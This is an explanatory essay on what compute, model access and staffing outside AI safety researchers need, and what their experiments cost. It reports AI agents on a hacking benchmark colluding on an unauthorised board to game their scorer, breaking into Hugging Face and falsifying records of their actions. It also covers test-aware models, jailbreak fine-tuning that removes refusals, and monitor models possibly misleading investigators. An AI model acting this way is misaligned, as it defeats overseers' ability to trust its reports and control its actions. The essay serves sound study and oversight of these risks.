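# Compute and research infrastructure for AI safety research outside the frontier labs

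## What safety researchers need in order to run experiments

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to find, explain or prevent that behaviour. Some of it is theoretical, but much of it is now experimental. A researcher puts an existing model, such as one of the language models behind ChatGPT or Claude, in some situation and records what it does, or alters the model and looks at what changes. These experiments need compute, the processing capacity for training or running AI models, and a few companies hold a great deal of it. Those that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and public institutes also do safety research, usually with much less hardware and without the newest models on their own machines. Governments,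 charities and the labs themselves have tried several ways of supplying these outside groups, and people disagree about how much good it does.

### Chips and what they do

A language model is a very long list of numbers, and running it takes an enormous number of multiplications. Most of these are independent of one another, so an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), can do many at once on its thousands of small arithmetic units. The chip's own fast memory matters as much as its speed. A model with 32 billion numbers, at two bytes each, fills 64 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a common research chip, holds 80, which leaves only a little room for working data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), a study from the Mila institute in Montreal, used one H100 for most runs on models up to this size but needed two for Qwen3-32B.

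A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour, so running eight chips for three hours uses 24 GPU-hours. The unit is useful for bills and grant applications but less useful for comparing experiments, because a new chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. Researchers who care about that difference instead count FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

Training a model from scratch starts with random numbers and adjusts them, over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), until the model predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on much less data. Running a model computes an answer without changing its numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about $6ND$ FLOP and running takes about $2ND$, where $N$ is how many numbers the model contains and $D$ is how many tokens it processes. Training therefore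 takes only about three times as much compute per token as running the same model. Nearly all the difference in compute between a frontier training run and a university experiment comes from $N$ and $D$.

For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. The largest stage of that work used about 90 million tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to roughly $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Training a model of the same size from scratch on an illustrative ten trillion tokens would take about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the fine-tuning stage would take about ten GPU-hours and the full training run more than a million. The team's total use will have been higher than ten GPU-hours, because it also ran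 later training stages and a lot of tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also describes fine-tuning compute as small compared with that of the original training, but gives one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its original training.

Generating one answer from a model takes little compute, but safety experiments can require a great many answers. Heidari and colleagues did no training, but in one part of their study they altered the models' internal activity in different places and by different amounts, which took 3,380 runs of 1,000 prompts each, or about 3.4 million answers. They did this part on only four of their six models, citing computational constraints.

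### Weights and kinds of access

A model's weights are the numbers learned during training. Anyone who has them can copy the model, run it and change it. Weights saved partway through training also let a researcher study when a behaviour first appears, which the finished weights alone cannot show. The developer of the Olmo models publishes these intermediate versions. Heidari and colleagues used them to show that the models' internal activity already differed between test prompts and ordinary ones before any fine-tuning, and that the difference became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning.

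An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Researchers can use such a model to test whether outsiders could remove its safety training. BadLlama, a project the Center for AI Safety lists in *CAIS Compute Cluster*, did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, cutting the rate at which the model refused harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. Researchers who download the weights avoid the cost of training a model but must still pay to run it, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that open weights become less valuable to users if models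 come to need far more computing for each answer.

API access means sending text to a model on its developer's servers and receiving its output, without seeing the weights. This is enough to study whether a model can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from ordinary use, and say which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Researchers with ordinary API access cannot find out whether a model has recognized that it is in a test but not said so, because the evidence for that would be inside the model.

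White-box access lets a researcher read or change a model's weights and internal activity. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used it to test whether awareness of being tested affects a model's compliance with harmful requests. They located a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness and pushed several open models towards or away from it. This changed how willing the models were to comply, though not in the same way for every model.

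Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term for partial views, such as the probability the model assigned to each token, and for fine-tuning on the researcher's own data through the developer's interface. They also note that white-box access doesn't require handing over the weights. A lab can let a researcher inspect the model's internal activity through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. So anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model has white-box access to it, and a lab with a closed model can give white-box access to a few people it trusts.

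### Who counts as an outside group

Among the university teams, Donnelly and colleagues work at academic institutes in Tübingen, and Heidari's team works at Mila. METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits. METR measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete, and Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions. Independent researchers mostly rely on grants. The best-known public body is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and funds outside research. Its Alignment Project funded the work of Donnelly and colleagues.

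The line between research inside and outside the frontier labs is better drawn by who employs the researchers, who chooses the question, and who can block publication of the results than by who funds the work, because lab money turns up in many places. A university team with a lab grant counts as outside if the university employs its members and they decide what to study and publish, though readers should still be told about the grant.

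Contract testing is harder to classify. An organisation that a lab pays to test its model is still an outside organisation, and its own research is outside research. But if the lab picked the questions and controls what the testers may publish, that job is the lab's work. A tester that gets early access from the lab but sets its own questions is doing outside research.

A fellow whose stipend, chips and supervisor all come from a lab counts as inside the lab during the fellowship, regardless of their employment contract. A fellow who takes the same lab's money to a university for their own project counts the same as a university team with a lab grant. Researchers also move between institutions, so it makes more sense to classify the work than the person. Sahar Abdelnabi, for example, was at Microsoft for the 2025 steering study and at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen for the 2026 one.

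### Four needs, and an experiment that has all of them

Researchers who say they lack compute may be short of chips, but they may also lack access to the model they want to study, have nobody on the team who can get the software working, or be barred from running the experiment by a contract or a company's rules. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a cluster of 80 A100 chips for safety researchers and gave it a dedicated support team. The cluster has stopped taking new outside applications. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) lists software environments and the technical staff to run them alongside GPUs as things computing research now depends on.

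A project that sounds simple, measuring whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, shows how the four needs differ. "Believes" here means only that something in the model's processing marks the situation as a test. The question matters because developers rely on tests when deciding whether to release a model, and a model that behaves well only under test would pass them. It is also unsettled. Abdelnabi and Salem found that test awareness shifts safety behaviour, while Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

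To check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, anyone with API access can give it the same harmful requests with and without a note saying that this is a test, and compare how often it complies. But the note changes the input, so a difference in behaviour might come from the wording rather than from the model's belief. The model may also take the requests without the note for a test. A better design keeps the text the same and directly changes the model's internal representation of being tested.

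That design needs chips because researchers have to run the model themselves instead of querying it through a paid API. A 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four H100s would be enough to load any of the models in Heidari's steering study, but 3,380 runs would take a long time. A team without suitable chips would have to go back to putting notes in the prompt.

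Compute alone does not give researchers access to a model's internals. A university could own a thousand H100s and still be unable to look inside Claude. Donnelly and colleagues report results from AISI's tests of two successive versions. When AISI asked the model after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent, but the rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A researcher who reads only the newer model's text will therefore miss most of the cases in which it recognises a test. An outside team without white-box access to Claude can run the experiment on an open model such as Qwen or Olmo, but I would not count on the result carrying over, because results already differ so much between open models.

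A team with chips and an open model still needs the engineering skill to build its experiment. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen to print a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, which gave them a label for checking other methods. They used GPT-4.1 to write the training documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro to edit the model's reasoning and GPT-5.6 Terra to judge it, then tested the resulting model on 16 sets of prompts. None of the three kinds of tool they tried could reliably detect from the model's internal activity that it had recognised a test. They call building such a model costly because every stage needs its own checks. Shared software reduces some of this work. Li and colleagues, for example, made their benchmark work with any test written for Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. But Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane warned in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022)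 that running large models takes engineering skill that academics and students often lack.

Researchers also need permission, which is easy to overlook. The experiment requires many harmful requests, which look much like misuse on an API. Anderljung and colleagues list developers' ability to monitor use and enforce their terms of service as an advantage of APIs, but the same monitoring can flag a safety researcher. The lab also has to agree to deeper access to a closed model, or to any access before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to frontier systems as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to sending text and reading the output. Labs that agree may still allow little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas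 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests, but the steering experiment would need new ones for a model that nobody outside the lab had handled before, so even a team with chips, engineers and white-box access could run out of time.

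## Why safety research outside the frontier labs might deserve support

Chips are only one of the things outside groups need, so the case for supplying compute has to rest on more than their having little of it. It takes four premises:

1. Frontier labs leave some valuable safety research undone, or do it in a way that gives other people little reason to trust the results.
2. Outside groups could do this research.
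3. Lack of compute and infrastructure is what stops them.
4. Supplying compute and infrastructure does more good than other uses of the money, and no greater harm.

All four have to hold, and what a funder should do depends on which one fails. If outside groups could not do the missing research, a funder should instead try to change what the labs do. If they could do it but lack staff or access to models, buying them chips would be a mistake. A funder might also accept that outside groups need chips but think that salaries would do more good, or worry that the work would make AI systems more capable rather than safer.

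The first premise combines two complaints about the labs' safety research, one about its quantity and one about whether it can be trusted. These need different evidence, because a lab could do a lot of safety research that outsiders had no reason to believe, or a small amount that was entirely trustworthy.

### Why a lab might do too little

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. A published safety finding fits this description well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method for catching deceptive behaviour would cost $10 million to develop, and would save each of five labs $4 million and the rest of the world $30 million. The method is worth $50 million in all, yet no lab would develop it alone, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. More generally, if the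 work costs $c$ and is worth $b$ to each of $n$ labs and $w$ to everyone else, a lab acting alone goes ahead only if $b > c$, but the work is worth doing whenever $nb + w > c$. The lab could keep the method secret, but then its rivals would have to go without it or pay to discover it again.

A lab that uses chips for safety research also gives up more than the money it spends running them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its compute between serving customers, training stronger models and making models safer. A chip used for safety research earns nothing from customers and does not move the lab ahead of its rivals. Gan cites the registration statement for Anthropic's planned share listing, in which the company reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Safety researchers at such a company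 compete for compute with customers it is already turning away or slowing down.

Labs have selfish reasons to make their models safer. A business will not let an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) near its files if the agent ignores instructions, so a lab can make money by fixing this. According to the same registration statement, Anthropic has delayed releases and limited the availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up, which presumably cost it revenue. Based on the public-good argument, we should therefore expect labs to neglect work that mostly helps their rivals or people who will never be customers, and work that might show that a product should not be sold. We can't tell from the argument how much they neglect it.

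Even where the labs leave a gap in research, outside groups may not be short of chips. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 per cent of them in academia, on research that collects data directly from people. Respondents agreed that such research was valuable, for example for learning how AI systems affect their users, but it remains rare in the published literature. The main practical obstacles they named were time, funding and finding participants. Universities neglect this work too, and a bigger computing cluster would not help them find participants.

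### What the labs devote to safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that labs report, among other things, how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its own research compute went to safety. The estimate covers a single week, July 13–20 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), and Gan points out that it relies on best-effort labelling of which jobs were safety work. One week could easily be unusual, since a large training run would lower the safety share and a round of tests before a release would raise it.

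The figure is probably too low because, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company labelled compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Press accounts also mention a figure of 12 per cent, but they disagree about what it measures. The Indian Express describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out itself, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that AI-driven work uses. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 per cent depending on the type of research. The 6 per cent figure is safer to use.

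Safety work gets a small share of a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the registration statement that Gan cites. If half of that went to research, and if the July week was typical, safety work used about $170 million of compute in three months. By comparison, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. So even a lab that spends too little on safety, by the public-good argument, can spend several times what a leading nonprofit has to operate on.

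In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise, pledging 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge did not cover compute secured later, so if OpenAI's supply grew tenfold over the four years, the pledged amount would come to 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI dissolved the team in charge of that work in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

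In a 2024 *Science* article that Gan also cites, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's share, but the comparison is loose because budgets include salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers work that Anthropic may not have labelled as safety. The one-third figure is also a recommendation about priorities, so falling short of it does not show that a lab left any particular experiment undone.

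### Making the labs pay

A donor might ask why anyone should buy chips for universities when AI companies could shift more of their own compute to safety. On the same rough assumptions, moving one more percentage point of Anthropic's research compute to safety would be worth about $110 million a year, three times Redwood's grant. That compute would go to people who already have the newest models and the engineers to use them. Two groups have proposed ways to bring about such a shift. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. IFP, a think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and give companies that pass them incentives to move resources either into wider use of AI or into making automated research safer.

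Gan's model gives some idea of what a higher share might buy. It assumes that a lab starts with 5 per cent of its compute in safety research, that half of its progress on safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share $s$:

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

Here $y$ is the speed at which safety knowledge accumulates, with 1 as the starting speed. Doubling the share to 10 per cent raises $y$ by about a fifth. Raising it to 14.8 per cent, the most that the model's customers can fund at a constant rate under its main limit on lost services, raises $y$ by a little over a third. In the model's main scenario, this lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to about 58 per cent. Those probabilities come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. Still, any university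 programme would struggle to match a fall of that size from shifting a tenth of one lab's compute.

A charity cannot order a lab to do this. Governments could, but the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan notes. A private funder's realistic alternatives to buying compute are to pay for things like salaries, or to campaign for such a rule without knowing whether it will pass.

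The model also leaves out the problem of trust, because its regulator can see what the lab's compute is doing and its lab has no aims of its own. A real lab under a 15 per cent rule would choose the projects and decide which to label as safety research. Gan acknowledges that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so somebody outside the lab would have to be competent enough to check. The square root in the model also means that each extra chip adds less than the one before, and a lab that already spends $170 million a quarter is some way along that curve. Outside groups working on different questions may be near the start of their own curves, where a small amount of compute adds more. Gan does not model this, and it would not hold if the outside groups were repeating the labs' work.

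### Judging one's own product

A lab that tests its own model stands to lose money if the test goes badly. This can affect the result even if nobody cheats, because employees of the company that wants to release the model decide which tests to run, what score counts as dangerous and how long to keep looking for problems.

Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out its rules for developing and releasing riskier models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the 2026 revision, interprets the revision as taking back an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, at least when the company isn't in the lead. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world might end up less safe. That may well be true, but it still means that the company's decision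 about what is safe enough depends partly on what its rivals are doing. Anthropic seems aware of the difficulty. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, where the company assesses its own progress towards its charter, its president Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith.

METR's check of an Anthropic risk report shows what an outside reader can add. The February 2026 report covered the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It also criticises a survey of Anthropic staff. One respondent had never directly given the answer about Opus 4.6 that the report attributed to them, and the review assumes Anthropic will correct this. Organisations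 are bad at catching weak arguments in their own work when they agree with the conclusion, since nobody inside has much reason to reopen it.

Redwood Research has challenged a different claim, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a gain in staff productivity roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this threshold is far too high. If the gain is like making each worker several times faster, a speed-up of around five times might be enough to double progress. The post presents this figure as a guess, but the conversion from staff productivity to overall progress matters so much that a reader who saw only Anthropic's estimate could badly underestimate how close the doubling is.

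METR's review and Redwood's reply both support the claim that outsiders can do useful safety work, but they are weak evidence for buying anyone a cluster, because they needed documents and people who could think clearly about them rather than compute. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that research groups without industrial-scale hardware may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about frontier systems. He thinks universities should be able to do so without depending on the companies they are assessing. *Future of compute review*, a submission by AI governance experts to a British government review of computing policy, similarly recommends more compute for academics, partly because it would improve scrutiny of commercial research. Both arguments apply only to claims that outsiders can test by running a model. An outside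 team could use a cluster to check whether a published method works on open-weight models, but not to find out whether a staff survey was reported correctly.

### Six days at OpenAI

Labs hold the newest models, the records of what those models have done, and many of the people best able to make sense of both. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation from one another. Nobody could have investigated the incident just by running an open-weight model such as Qwen at a university. OpenAI gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes that access in unusual detail, so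 it is good evidence of what outside groups can do and what they need to do it.

The outsiders spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because the first sets of data were too limited. It gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they got nearly 1,200, found by a better method, a simple search for agents that had used the board. They then looked for the agent that had written each of 100 random messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the agents' relevant activity on the board, apart from missing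 fragments. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the material.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets are. They looked for ways to cheat, found each other, and began working together to trick the program that would score them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's earlier account as agents breaking in to steal solutions. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would not remove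 the agents' main motive. The investigators also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small tests.

The investigation was limited in scope and access. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators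 could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not inspect the systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators could say whether a removal was important, and they reported no important removals beyond those they marked in the text.

One LessWrong commenter, responding to a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. This criticism of the arrangement seems fair, but it doesn't weaken the findings much. They rest on a large amount of raw material that OpenAI would have found difficult to doctor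 in a few weeks, and some of them embarrassed the company.

The investigation is a stronger argument for supporting outside groups than for giving them compute. Once OpenAI gave them access, three people without its staff or systems produced a detailed account of a very complicated event. OpenAI supplied the computing, and a cluster elsewhere would probably have been useless for most of the work because the transcripts were confidential. Separate hardware could have helped in one respect. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Running a different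 developer's model on hardware the investigators controlled would have removed that particular worry, provided OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to be moved there.

Outsiders have had access to unreleased models in cases besides this emergency. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information about how the companies were using them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without people knowing. None of the four companies would have been well placed to reach this conclusion about the other three. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If that happens, the labs'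 advantage in models and data will shrink relative to the few organisations they choose, but stay about the same relative to everyone else.

Research on how people use AI depends on the labs in the same way. Anthropic describes a programme in which it gave researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR summaries of Claude conversations, sorted into clusters. The company decided what to share, and it removed or redacted clusters covering 3 to 4.3 per cent of the conversations in the part of the data it reviewed. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and write first drafts, which Anthropic checked for accuracy about the method and data. Anthropic has since published exactly what it gave them, so other people can check their work. OpenAI did not do the same with the Hugging Face transcripts, though there may be good security reasons for that.

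Outside groups are not entirely free of the industry's interests either. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned. Much of the funding for scrutinising AI companies could then depend on those companies' value. This conflict of interest is weaker than that of working for the lab, because a single finding about one model is unlikely to change a foundation's budget. Still, a nonprofit that refuses payment from the company it is investigating may not be fully independent.

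### Whether the results get used

Outside research can be correct and still have no effect on the labs' models. If a university team finds a better way to detect deception, it cannot install the method in ChatGPT or Claude. A lab has to decide the method is worth adopting, and its engineers then have to make it work on a model the team never tested it on. The method may fail there, since results can differ even between open models.

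This is a serious objection to paying for outside work on new safety techniques, and the cases above do little to answer it. METR expected its review to correct a sentence or two in a document. The investigators at OpenAI had no authority to examine the company's remedies, let alone choose them. The best reply is that publishing a technique makes it available to every lab at once, which labs are slow to do themselves, according to the public-good argument. A lab that gets a finished method free only has to weigh the benefit against the cost of adopting it. In the invented example above, each lab would gain $4 million from a method that somebody else had paid $10 million to develop, and would adopt it if adoption cost less than $4 million.

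Testing and investigation depend less on the lab's cooperation once the findings are in. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release, or a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its systems, can act on a finding that the developer would rather ignore. METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. For that work, outside groups have the advantage of independence, which a lab can't get by spending more internally, but they can't start until the lab opens its records.

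## What different safety experiments cost to run

The computing for one safety experiment can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to several hundred thousand dollars. The cost of a single run depends mostly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. The number of runs a project will need is harder to predict, and repeated runs can easily account for most of the total cost.

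### The price of a GPU-hour

The estimates below use a price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the figure for completed rentals on October 16, 2026 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That figure comes from an index of "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The median advertised price that week was $3.53 across 36 listings. The two prices come from different samples, so the gap between them doesn't measure what a group could save by negotiating, but a team that rents a few chips at short notice should expect to pay closer to the advertised price. Large clouds can charge much more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 an hour.

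These prices change quickly and sometimes rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, when short-notice capacity had sold out for every type of chip. A grant that would have bought 10,000 hours at the October rate bought about 7,200 in March. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), she also said that token prices, which users of AI services pay, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. So during 2026, sending a given amount of text to a hosted model became cheaper, while many groups that ran models on rented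 chips faced rising prices.

### Asking questions through an API

In the cheapest experiments, researchers send prompts to a model and study the answers. The cost is the number of answers times the tokens in each, times the price per token. For example, if the developer charged $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer would cost one cent.

How many answers a researcher needs depends on how rare the behaviour is and how precisely they want to measure it. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about

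$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

independent answers. If a model complies with about 5 per cent of harmful requests, and the researcher wants to know that figure to within one percentage point, $n$ comes to about 1,825. At a cent each, that is $18. Even a study that repeats the measurement on ten models under five conditions would cost about $900, and the researchers would need no chips of their own.

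Running a standard test on a model can cost only a few cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined past token prices with the number of tokens that models used on such tests. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the median cost of one run was 8 cents among models that had at some time offered the best score for their price.

### Reading a model's internal activity

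To study the inside of an open-weight model, researchers need enough GPU memory to hold it. The weights need memory equal to the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, or at least two 80-gigabyte H100s, with 20 gigabytes left for working data. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed for the weights, but the rounding slightly changes the activity that researchers want to measure.

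A single newer chip with more memory can hold the same model, though not necessarily for less money. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, plenty for a 70-billion-parameter model. It cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, while two H100s at $2.74 each would cost $5.48 an hour. The B300 would finish many jobs sooner, so which is cheaper depends on the experiment.

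Once the model is in memory, reading its activity on a set of prompts takes little time because it needs only one pass over the text, at about two operations per parameter per token. For 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, a 70-billion-parameter model performs $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, which takes about six minutes on an H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed. Loading the weights from a slow disk could take longer.

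Researchers can learn a lot by running prompts through a model and recording its activations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions as well. They could predict how well the fine-tuned model would score on individual questions from the original model's activations as it read the evaluation prompts, without using any answers. They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that those for the training prompts and the evaluation prompts had shifted in moderately to highly similar ways. Both measurements require white-box access, but neither requires a large cluster.

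Experiments cost more when the model has to write answers while researchers alter its activity. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The largest part of the steering study by Heidari and colleagues at Mila involved 3.4 million answers. If each answer had 500 tokens, the model had 32 billion parameters and the chip reached 10 per cent of its peak speed, that part would take about 300 GPU-hours, or almost two weeks on a single H100, and cost about $830. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because it depends heavily on the length of the answers and on how many prompts the chip processes together.

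Researchers can sometimes save money by using a smaller model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) uses test scores for more than 5,000 open models to track how large a model had to be to reach a given score. The size needed to average 35 per cent across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Some developers may have tuned their models to do well on those tests, as Puri acknowledges, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Still, experiments that only need a model to follow complicated instructions can now use a smaller one than before. Small models are less suitable for questions about the largest models, because the results may not carry over.

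### Fine-tuning a model to show a chosen fault

Safety researchers often train a fault into a model on purpose, so that they know what is wrong with it and can check whether a detection method finds it. Changing every weight takes far more memory than running the model. With Adam, a very common optimiser (the procedure that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights), a standard set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter:

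- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 for the gradient, which records how the weight should change
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight

For a 70-billion-parameter model, this comes to 1.12 terabytes. Fourteen 80-gigabyte chips hold exactly that much, leaving no room for the training examples or intermediate results, so a team would need more.

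Most academic groups avoid this by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition to each weight matrix. If the matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the addition counts. Only $A$ and $B$ change, so there are $r(d+k)$ numbers to train instead of $dk$. With $r = 32$ and a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, that is 0.8 per cent as many. The 16-byte cost applies only to this small part, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 150 gigabytes before working memory instead of 1.12 terabytes. LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory, because the model still has to process every training example in full. The rule of thumb falls from about six operations per parameter per token to about four.

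Fine-tuning is very cheap for models that fit on one chip. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used LoRA with $r = 32$ to produce narrowly misaligned models, then trained some of them again on well-behaved examples to see whether that would repair them. Each run that introduced misalignment took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100 or similar chip, depending on model size, and would cost between 91 cents and $3.43 at the October price.

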